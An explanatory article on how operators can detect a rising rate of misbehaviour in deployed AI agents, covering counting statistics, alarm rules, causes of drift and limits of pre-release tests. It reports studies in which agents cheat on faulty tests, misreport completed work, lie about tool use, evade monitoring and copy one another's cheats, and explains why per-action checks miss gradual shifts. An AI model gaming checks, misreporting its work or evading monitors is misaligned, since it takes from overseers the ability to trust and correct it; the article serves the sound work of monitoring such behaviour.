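# Monitoring deployed AI agents for a risk that is increasing over time

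## Catching a known fault and catching a rising rate

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps on behalf of a user or an organisation. A coding agent, for instance, reads a code base, edits files, runs the tests and proposes the change for merging. A session is one run of an agent on one task. The operator records each session as a transcript, which contains the instructions, the agent's tool calls and their results. Monitoring after release largely means searching these transcripts for individual faults, which are things the agent should not have done. An operator can be very good at finding faults and still not know whether they are becoming more frequent.

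A busy operator has too many transcripts for people to read, so a second model, the judge, reads them and flags possible misbehaviour. Human reviewers check the flags, and each instance they confirm is an event. The operator adds up the events for each day or week. An alarm rule, which can be as simple as a daily limit, then determines from the series of counts whether to raise an alarm.

In practice, there can be more steps between a transcript and an alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes five for the company's internal traffic: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people, who are meant to step in before an incident escalates. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors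 the main current oversight of agents inside the companies that develop them.

The operator chooses what counts as an event, and every later number depends on that choice. One possible definition comes from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the federal government's term "super intelligence" for AI, defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This excludes cases where an agent obeys an instruction planted by an attacker, because somebody did instruct it. Near-misses, which carried a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one, have their own category. An operator that also counts near-misses will have a higher total, and the two counts may not rise and fall together.

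Calculating a rate also requires dividing the number of events by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have occurred. Exposure can be measured in sessions, actions or agent-hours. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, estimated from 8,600 real coding-agent sessions that severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in around 2% of sessions.

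### Three targets

The easiest target is a fixed signal, a pattern specified in advance that a judge can recognise in a single session. In one of Zhang's cases, for example, an agent deleted a failing test and then reported the integration tests as converted. A judge can catch that with one transcript and a description of the pattern, without knowing what happened in earlier sessions.

A step is a sudden and lasting change in the rate, like one that might follow a new model version or a new tool. No single transcript can show it, so the operator needs dated counts, with their exposure, from before and after the change. If the step is large, a week or two of data on either side may be enough.

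A slow rise has no such before and after, because each day looks like the day before it. The change becomes visible only in counts made over a long period. Those counts all need to use the same definition of an event and a judge of the same quality. The operator also needs a reference rate from before the rise began, or at least from early in it.

Suppose a judge flags every violation and reviewers confirm each one within the hour. They close two cases a day in spring and four a day in autumn. They handle every case correctly, but the procedure doesn't detect a rising rate because it reviews each case separately. To detect one, someone has to record the date of each case, divide the number of cases in each period by the number of sessions, keep the spring rate for comparison, and decide in advance how large an increase calls for action.

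Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes a change in the question asked of a deployed system, from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" Xie proposes scoring each completed interaction, estimating how the scores behave in a reference period, and applying a running rule that detects persistent departures from that pattern. In Xie's simplest model, the scores shift in a single step from one distribution to another at an unknown date. Xie also allows for behaviour that keeps changing after that date, which includes a slow rise.

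### The example fleet

A made-up fleet of agents shows how hard the slow rise is to see. The fleet runs 10,000 sessions a day. At the start it produces on average 2 confirmed events a day, a rate of 1 in 5,000 sessions, and from then on the average rises by 0.02 events a day each day:

expected events on day t = 2 + 0.02t

By day 100 the expected count is 4 and the rate has doubled. The number of sessions, the kind of work and the judge all stay the same, so the doubling is real. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the rise. The starting rate is low, about a hundredth of the rate that Zhang found for either behaviour. At 2%, the same fleet would produce 200 events a day, and a doubling would be hard to miss. An increase is harder to detect when events are rare, as operators hope the most serious kinds of misbehaviour will be.

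Daily counts vary by chance. When many sessions each carry a small, independent chance of an event, the daily total follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a mean of 2, the standard deviation is about 1.4, roughly seventy times the daily increase of 0.02. Before the rise begins, the fleet has no events on about 14% of days and five or more on about 5%. On day 100, when the rate has doubled, the chance of two or fewer events is still 24%. Someone comparing one day before the rise with day 100 would find the higher count on day 100 only about 73% of the time. Counts vary even more than a Poisson distribution predicts if events cluster, for example because one broken tool causes events in a dozen sessions in an afternoon.

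Counting events over longer periods helps, but slowly. Thirty days at the starting rate bring 60 events on average, give or take about 8. The first thirty days of the rise bring about 69, which is barely outside that range. Days 71 to 100 bring about 111, an unmistakable increase if the earlier count of 60 is still available for comparison.

If the rate had instead jumped from 2 to 4 overnight, the first week would have had about 28 events compared with the normal 14. That is an excess of about 14, while chance variation is less than 4. In the first week of the slow rise, the expected excess is about half an event.

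### False alarms and delay

An alarm rule can fail by firing when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or by firing late. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean time until the rule fires. When the rate has not changed, this is the mean time to a false alarm, so longer is better. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. In Xie's formulation, the alarm fires when a running statistic first exceeds a limit chosen to control false alarms. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

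The crudest rule for the example fleet is to raise an alarm on any day with five or more events. At the starting rate, this rule fires by chance about once every 19 days, and staff will soon learn to ignore it. Raising the limit to eight increases the average run length at the starting rate to roughly two and a half years, but the rule then has only about a 5% chance of firing on day 100, when the rate has doubled.

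The number of extra events grows faster than the delay in catching the rise. Over the first 50 days, the rise adds about 25 events to what the fleet would have produced anyway, and over the first 100 days it adds about 100.

### When every action is permitted

The example fleet produces events to count, but *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) considers an agent whose behaviour changes without triggering any rule. Many agent systems check each tool call against a list of prohibitions, and Fernandez treats the result as a signal that is 1 if a session contains a violation and 0 if it does not. When authorising the agent, the operator also had some expectation of how it would behave over a whole session, including the mix of actions. Perhaps three quarters would be harmless reads and queries, with only an occasional riskier action.

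The argument assumes what Fernandez calls local observability, meaning that the check evaluates each action on its own against a fixed list, without reference to the expected mix. A session with the wrong mix can still give a signal of 0, because any forbidden actions in it can be replaced with permitted ones while leaving the mix wrong. A normal session also gives 0, so a procedure that uses only the signal cannot tell the two apart. Fernandez calls this the Non-Identifiability Theorem and derives from it that behaviour can move further and further from the expected mix while the signal stays at 0.

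The result is mathematically thin, because if the check ignores the mix, it follows almost at once that the check cannot detect a change in the mix. The theorem as stated is also slightly too strong, since it requires only that some sessions match the operator's expectation and some do not. An operator who expects only "no forbidden actions" meets that condition, and the check identifies such behaviour perfectly. The theorem needs the further premise that the expectation concerns the mix, which is introduced only in the proof. Fernandez anticipates the charge of triviality and replies that the result holds for every possible list of prohibitions, so no redesign of the rules will avoid this limit. That is correct, and useful to an operator who usually adds another rule after each incident.

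Fernandez also writes that every practical enforcement mechanism known to the author satisfies the assumption. That may be nearly true of checks that block tool calls, but it is not true of monitoring in general, where a judge may read the whole transcript. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared monitors of both kinds. A keyword monitor that looked at one step at a time caught 44.7% of violations. A Markov monitor, which estimates from an agent's current state how likely a violation is to follow, caught 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe sessions. Extra context alone was not enough. Giving a language-model judge a window of three steps raised the share of violations it caught only from 52.6% to 57.9%, and raised its wrong flags from 38.2% to 47.1%. All of these monitors judge single sessions, so detecting a shift across thousands of sessions still requires comparing sessions from different dates.

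Fernandez's trials illustrate the argument more than they test it. In the main simulation, an agent chose among six tools for 300 steps. The check could not have fired, because neither of the two forbidden tools was among the six, and delegation (agents handing work to other agents) never went past five levels when the limit was ten. In one scenario, the agent's choices shifted gradually after step 50, from 75% safe, 20% borderline and 5% risky tools to 15% safe, 75% borderline and 10% risky. Fernandez's alternative, the Invariant Measurement Layer, keeps a fixed snapshot of the first 50 steps, because a reference updated with recent data would absorb the drift. It scores later behaviour on the change in the tool mix, the average riskiness of the tools and the change in delegation depth. The score crossed its threshold at step 256, about 200 steps after the drift began. In a run of 1,000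 steps, it crossed at step 794, as expected if the same total shift came more slowly.

Most of these results come from a single random seed. A trial in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, used six seeds and reached the threshold an average of 126 steps after the drift began, but a mock model rather than a language model chose the tools, using preset probabilities. Every scenario contained drift by design, so the trials give no false-alarm rate, and a detection delay means little without one.

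*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI governance in finance, provides a better-controlled comparison. It gave two monitors the same data, 400 decisions per step, and limited both to false alarms on at most 5% of clean episodes. The monitor that compared the observed mix of actions with the expected mix gave a median warning of 65 steps before an observable violation, while the monitor that tracked only the frequency of prohibited actions gave 12 steps. This drift was also constructed, so that permitted actions shifted first and prohibited ones rose later, and the paper limits its claim to drift of that form. How often real agents drift in that order is an open question.

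An operator therefore faces two gaps. In the example fleet, violations trigger individual flags, and counting these over time is enough to reveal the rise. In Fernandez's scenarios, the count stays at zero, and the operator would see a change only by also tracking the mix of permitted actions over time.

### How far practice has come

Few operators appear to maintain either series well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US standards institute NIST published in March as AI 800-4, gives the broadest account. It draws on three workshops held in spring 2025 and on 87 papers, and describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". The gaps it lists include baselines and the thresholds at which a deviation should trigger a review. The barriers include detecting drift, the cost of tracking anything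 over a long period, and a shortage of confirmed labels for checking a monitor's output. One participant asked whether anybody had established performance baselines, and another said it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly was found.

Their report presents the distinction between faults and trends as an open question. Participants wanted to know how to think about monitoring "from a long-term temporal perspective", whereas current practice starts from incidents, and one remarked that the incidents people track depend heavily on news coverage. These are near-verbatim notes of what invited experts found difficult in 2025, so they show where practitioners felt stuck but not what share of operators keep a usable time series. Similarly, Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reported in November on a study which found that the inability to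 establish baselines made agents harder to secure.

Official guidance is starting to cover incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to monitor for unexpected activity, validate their monitors, and decide in advance on indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses those who train and evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those who deploy them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, listed monitoring and evidence collection among the work still to be done.

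## How misbehaviour can become more frequent after release

The example fleet's rate of misbehaviour doubles in 100 days for no stated reason. The operator of a real fleet would want to know the cause, and the shape of the curve can help identify it. A new model tends to produce a sudden jump, whereas tasks that gradually get longer produce a steady rise. Agents that copy one another can produce a curve that stays low for months and then climbs quickly.

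### Two clocks

Risk can grow within a session as it gets longer, and across sessions over weeks. Suppose the example fleet's sessions last 50 steps and each step has a 1 in 250,000 chance of an event, which gives the starting rate of 1 in 5,000 sessions. If the average session then grows steadily from 50 steps to 100 over 100 days, the rate doubles, even though no single step has become riskier. If instead the risk of a step grows in proportion to the number of steps before it, doubling the session length quadruples the rate, to 8 events a day.

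*SafetyDrift* estimated how risk changes within a session by running Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks. After each step, it assigned the agent one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. The transition probabilities between levels imply that an agent starting at "safe" has no chance of a violation on its first step, about a 5% chance on its second and about 9% by its fifth, where the risk stops rising.

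*SafetyDrift* also states that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. This follows from the design of the paper's model, not from observation. In the model, "violated" is permanent and every other level has some chance of leading to it, so an endless session must end in a violation. Real sessions stop when the task is done. In debugging and system administration, the chance of a violation within five steps was below 5% from any level.

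An agent's behaviour can change within a session or from one session to the next, and a monitor designed to detect one kind of change can miss the other. If every session starts safe and ends risky, and sessions stay the same length, the daily totals can stay flat for months. A monitor that compares the later steps of a session with its early steps can miss a change that affects the whole session. Fernandez's measurement layer, for example, takes its reference from the first 50 steps. If a change to the agent's instructions has altered its behaviour from the first step, the reference already includes the altered behaviour and the session looks stable.

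### A new model or a new prompt

A new model affects every session that runs on it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. One kind of misbehaviour was new in GPT-5.1, so its frequency jumped when that model was released. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

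Misbehaviour can rise sharply after a switch to another model version, even one from the same provider. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compared 12 models from three providers and found that the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. Rates varied over four times more between versions from the same provider than between the providers' averages. That ratio exaggerates the contrast because averaging several models shrinks differences, and one model's rate is based on only 21 emails, but rates still varied widely within each provider.

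Adding one sentence to a prompt may be enough to make misbehaviour more frequent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report an impossible task. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were also told that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in the comparison group, which worked in teams and didn't see that sentence. Teamwork might explain part of the difference, but in another experiment only 7% of agents working alone without the sentence cheated, so the sentence probably explains most of it.

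A gradual rollout can make a one-time increase in the rate of misbehaviour look like a steady rise. Suppose a new model has twice the old model's rate and the operator moves 1% of the traffic to it each day. The fleet then averages 2 + 0.02t events on day t, the same curve as the example fleet. Measuring each model separately would show that both have a flat rate per unit of traffic.

### Wider permissions and longer tasks

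Permissions determine which events are possible. Under *SafetyDrift*'s rules, a violation requires sensitive data, a network tool and an action that cannot be undone, so an agent without network access can read every password in the company without committing one. If the operator then grants network access to one team after another, the violation rate jumps in each team when it gets access and rises gradually across the whole fleet.

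Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to misbehave, and may also make each step riskier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use it misbehaved in ways that the tests before release had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. If longer sessions have both more steps and more risk at each step, the rate of misbehaviour per session would grow faster than session length. OpenAI gave examples but no rates, so how much faster is unknown. It also reported that training the model to remember instructions helped, so this kind of rise can be reversed.

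### Memory and inherited context

Some agents carry notes, conversation history or unfinished work from one session to the next, so their risk of misbehaviour may grow with age. If the operator keeps starting new agents and retiring old ones, the average age stays the same, and so does the fleet's rate of misbehaviour, even though each agent gets worse over its life. The fleet's rate would rise if all the agents had started in the same month.

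Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent inherits another agent's history in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund and were told to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to favour the environment instead. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how much of the money was in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed near zero.

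The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

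Part of this drift came from the portfolio, since a model that takes over a fund full of the wrong stocks scores badly until it sells them. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their prompt explicitly said that the instructions covered the whole budget. When they removed that requirement, GPT-5-mini did markedly worse. Drift was greater when the goal changed after 32 steps rather than 16.

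The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B kept noticeable drift after taking over under pressure. The trading experiments used ten random seeds each and the emergency-room experiments used five, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results still raise a practical problem for an operator who upgrades the model and keeps the old histories, because a test with a blank history would have found almost nothing wrong with most of these models.

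Seeing a cheat seems to affect later work much less when only notes are carried over than when the full conversation is. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat on one problem and then worked on a second problem with no cheat in view. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat on the first. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

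Misbehaviour may also persist from one session to the next in real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for cases where a developer objected to what the agent had done. After a session with such a case, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Carried-over context could explain the difference, but so could a difficult code base or a demanding developer.

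*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports results from 847 simulated workflows. Drift begins after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drift. Later papers repeat such figures, but they are not the missing measurements of agents ageing in use. Rath calls the figures simulated or projected where they first appear, but later uses phrases such as "our data shows" and refers to observation windows of up to 18 months, which may explain the confusion.

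The figure of 73 also depends heavily on how Rath defined drift. Rath's stability index combines 12 measures over windows of 50 interactions, so the median of 73 falls soon after the first full window ends. Rath's method section defines drift as the index staying below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but the figure of 73 uses a looser limit of 0.85. This makes the figure a poor basis for deciding when to restart an agent.

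### Imitation between agents

When agents can see one another's work, misbehaviour by one can cause others to misbehave. Vaid tested this in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The other 191 were free to do either. On the first of two problems, 11% of these cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

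The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the initial 11%, because its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the free agents. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had no cheat to copy. The network curve therefore probably combines imitation with cheating that began independently, and it starts too high to show a slow early phase.

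The spread of cheating also depended on the task and the model. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment where agents could see their teammates' work, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible to it. All the tasks were programming problems, and nobody knows how many days in a working fleet would correspond to one round of the experiment.

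How far misbehaviour spreads by imitation depends on how many further events each event causes. Suppose the example fleet has 2 independent events a day, and each event, copied or not, causes half a further event on average. Each chain of copies eventually ends, and the total levels off at 4 a day, so the increase looks like a gradual step. If each event causes more than one other on average, the total keeps growing until few agents are left to influence.

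This kind of growth is easy to overlook at first. If copied events start at 0.1 a day and double every 30 days, the fleet averages 2.8 events a day after 90 days, compared with 3.8 under the steady rise. After 180 days it averages 8.4, compared with 5.6.

Catching each cheat does not necessarily stop cheating from spreading, because other agents may still read the offending code. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the shared record cheated themselves. Warnings worked better in the networks. When the planted honest agents posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

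### Different users and tasks

A fleet's rate of misbehaviour can rise because its mix of tasks changes, even if every agent behaves the same as before on each task. In *SafetyDrift*, all 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. At those rates, a fleet that spends 10% of its sessions on communication and the rest on debugging would have violations in about 13% of sessions. If communication rose to 20% of sessions, the rate would be about 22%.

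The rates are probably too high, because *SafetyDrift* labelled steps mainly by the tools and files involved. Sending an email after reading customer records could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the personal details. But the arithmetic holds for any two kinds of work with different rates, and the curve can take almost any shape. A large new customer may cause a sudden jump, while gradual adoption by a sales department may cause a gradual rise.

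A single user can substantially change the total number of incidents. In Zhang's data, one person's sessions contained almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that person had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. If that user had left, the number of severe cases would have dropped by almost half without any improvement in the agents.

### What is known from real use

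Field data on how these rates change over time are scarce. Tang and colleagues have one of the longest public series, covering February 2025 to April 2026. The overall rate of misalignment per user message fell over that period, while violations of developers' explicit constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work each made up a growing share of the cases. Because the overall rate fell, the growing shares do not show that either became more frequent.

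The mix of work also changed. Sessions in a code editor had 0.132 cases per user message, compared with 0.051 for command-line sessions, which were concentrated in the later months. This could explain part of the overall fall. When Tang and colleagues checked the changing shares separately for each setting, the share of constraint violations still grew in both, but the growth in inaccurate self-reports was not statistically significant in either. Their method also depends on developers complaining, so the measured rate falls if developers start to fix small errors silently.

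Williams and colleagues provide the best public comparison across model versions, although it mostly covers chat rather than agents. They measured 20 categories of misbehaviour with the same grading procedure throughout. The typical category varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, but the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so the variation within a model's deployment may include small changes caused by new prompts as well as changes in what users asked. An operator who measures only at each release would miss all of this variation.

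Other field studies, including Zhang's, which gives figures of around 2%, measure how often agents misbehave but not how that changes over time. *Wink* (2026) ran classifiers on 10% of a coding assistant's daily traffic and found misbehaviour in about 29% of sessions, but its categories include failed tool calls, so this result is not comparable with Zhang's. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has studied publicly reported incidents, but converting these to a rate would require knowing how much people used the agents. No operator appears to have published monthly rates of confirmed serious events for its agents, along with each month's exposure and model version.

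## What tests before release can say about the starting rate

Tests before release give an operator a first estimate of the starting rate, but the operator also needs to know how far off that estimate could be. If the true starting rate is twice the estimate, an alarm meant to detect a doubling will go off within weeks even though the rate hasn't risen. Keeping a fixed set of test tasks also helps, because rerunning them later can show whether the agent itself has changed or only the work it is given. The operator should also write down limits before release, such as the highest early rate at which it will still expand the release, because nobody has results to defend yet.

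### What a clean test run proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent test sessions without an event. If each session carries a chance p of an event, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

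A run of 3,000 clean tests therefore gives an upper bound of 10 events per 10,000 sessions, five times the example fleet's starting rate of 2 per 10,000. The operator could not rule out nearly 10 events a day. An agent with exactly the fleet's starting rate would pass all 3,000 tests without an event 55% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the rate is lower than that.

Bounding the rate at 2 per 10,000 takes 15,000 tests with no events. An agent with that rate will average three events in 15,000 tests and has a 5% chance of none, so the operator will usually see a few events. Three events in 15,000 tests give a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 per 10,000. For the fleet, that is between one event every two or three days and almost six a day.

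These figures assume independent trials, but 3,000 runs of the same 30 tasks are not independent. If the task largely determines whether the agent misbehaves, the repeats mostly provide information about those 30 tasks. In the worst case, the effective n is 30 and the bound is 10%. The bound also covers only events that the judge would have caught.

Ruling out unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes even more data, since a reviewer may overlook a single odd case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A sample of about 700,000 conversations could then rule out any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three alone would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

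### How many events it takes to notice a doubling

After release, the operator can use the starting rate to predict the number of events in a period, m, and compare it with the actual count. Suppose the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a doubling. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 whatever the mean, which makes the calculation short. A doubling moves the typical square root from √m to √(2m), a shift of 0.414√m. The alarm limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the normal value, and the doubled value has to be another 0.84 above the limit. That makes about 2.49 standard deviations, or 1.24:

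0.414√m = 1.24, so √m ≈ 3 and m ≈ 9

The exact Poisson probabilities agree. If 9 events are predicted and the alarm is set at 15 or more, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate.

The example fleet produces 9 events in four and a half days. For something that happens twice a year, 9 events take four and a half years. Smaller changes need more data to detect. An increase of 50% needs about 31 predicted events, which take about two weeks for the fleet and 15 years for the rarer event.

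Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the starting rate is known exactly and that the doubling is complete when the period begins. If the operator estimates the starting rate from an earlier period of the same length, each period needs about 18 predicted events. That would take nine days before the change and nine days after it for the fleet, and nine years before and nine years after for the rarer event.

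### Harms too rare to count

A weekly chart of an event that happens twice a year shows mostly zeros. A time-between-events chart shows the gap between consecutive events, and the operator watches for gaps getting shorter. Hospitals use such charts for rare infections. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of a gap shorter than x is 1 − e^(−x/g), where g is the average gap. If use is growing, the operator should measure the gaps in sessions, since more sessions per day will shorten the gaps in days even if the rate per session is constant.

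With an average gap of six months, about 5% of gaps are shorter than nine days, so a rule that raises an alarm at any gap under nine days would give a false alarm about once a decade. If the rate rose tenfold, the rule would take about two months on average to raise an alarm, which may be soon enough to be useful. If the rate only doubled, it would take nearly three years. With the chart, the operator doesn't have to wait for the end of a fixed period, but a handful of events still provides limited information about the rate.

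The operator therefore has to track very rare harms through their precursors, the more common steps that usually come before them. Suppose the fleet's two daily events are deletions without permission, and two of these deletions a year destroy data permanently. A lasting doubling of all deletions would show up in less than a week of counts. The operator can infer a similar rise in the harm only if the share of deletions that destroy data stays about the same, so the choice of precursors matters, and the next section covers it.

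The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, shows that minor and severe misbehaviour need not increase together. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and its predecessor continue the same recorded coding tasks, then graded the results by severity. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more in several categories, but nearly all of it was minor, and the rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.01% for both models. An operator watching only minor misbehaviour would have expected severe cases to increase too. The test found no such increase, although a modest one would have been hard to detect at a rate of 0.01%.

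### Extrapolating from small tests

Some methods try to estimate the rate of a behaviour that would probably not appear in a small test. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one on the thousandth attempt, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of an unsafe answer for each prompt. They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

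Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. Under the pattern Jones and colleagues found, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then have about a 1 in 500 chance, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance. The behaviour would probably not have appeared in a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each.

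The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Their forecasts of how many prompts would regularly produce the behaviour were off by a factor of six or seven on average. In a second set of tests, which used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

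Errors of this size are acceptable for judging whether a failure is likely to appear at all once millions of people use the model, but they are much too large for a starting rate if the operator hopes to notice a doubling. The larger "deployments" were also simulated, with prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so the experiments do not show how well the method predicts real use. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because estimating a small probability for one task may mean running a long session hundreds of times. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest probability after release, which could serve as a precursor because it may rise before the first event.

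Another approach is to test risky tasks more often than they occur in deployment and then correct for the difference. Suppose the fleet has 2 events per 10,000 sessions, and 90% of them occur in the 5% of sessions that combine sensitive data with network access. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would contain 0.6 events on average, but 3,000 sessions from the risky 5% would contain about 11. Multiplying the event rate in the risky sessions by 5% gives their contribution to the fleet's rate, 1.8 per 10,000. This estimate misses the 0.2 per 10,000 that comes from untested tasks, and it would miss most events if the risky group left out the tasks where they occur.

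Researchers have developed more elaborate methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible in this range. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applied one of the more elaborate methods to 12 models and estimated how often they would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates hold for a reference distribution of prompts, so an operator would have to know how that distribution differs from the fleet's own work before using an estimate as a starting rate.

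### Replaying past work

Replaying recorded work avoids much of that problem, because the tasks come from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an existing model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. They graded the new responses and used the share with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Once the model was released, they graded real conversations in the same way.

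For GPT-5.4 they registered their categories, their scoring rule and a measurement window of two weeks before the release. They then improved the replay system after the release and replaced the forecasts, but did so before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts were therefore blind to the results without being true advance predictions. The following rates are per 100,000 responses:

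| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate and anticipated a threefold increase. The forecast for the calculator trick was 21 times too low and had the direction of change wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across three releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. It also reports that the method is limited to behaviours that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. An event that happens twice a year in the example fleet occurs about once in 1.8 million sessions,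 so it is too rare for this method to forecast.

Replay was most useful when the real rate changed substantially. When that rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. An operator who already has a good estimate of the old version's rate should therefore keep it as the default forecast and investigate if replay shows a large difference.

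Even a typical error in the forecast can cause a false alarm or make a real increase look smaller. If the forecast for the example fleet were 1.5 times too low, the operator would expect 1.33 events a day and get 2. The test described above would then have about an 80% chance of signalling an increase after 23 days, even though the agents had not changed. If the forecast were 1.5 times too high, a true doubling of the rate would look like an increase of only a third.

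Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect replica would have reduced the worst error for GPT-5.4 to about 2.5. A good replica is harder to build for agents, because they change files and call outside services. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' replies and gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to some services. A judge then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was a replay. With these additions, it wrongly picked the replay 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without them. Guessing would give 50%.

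Later results for agents are encouraging but give few numbers that anyone could check against real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replay predicted the new model would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of use by OpenAI's own staff found an increase of similar size. The company could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT because it had changed the replay system too much. To learn how accurate its forecasts are, an operator has to keep the old measuring procedure running until the outcomes are known.

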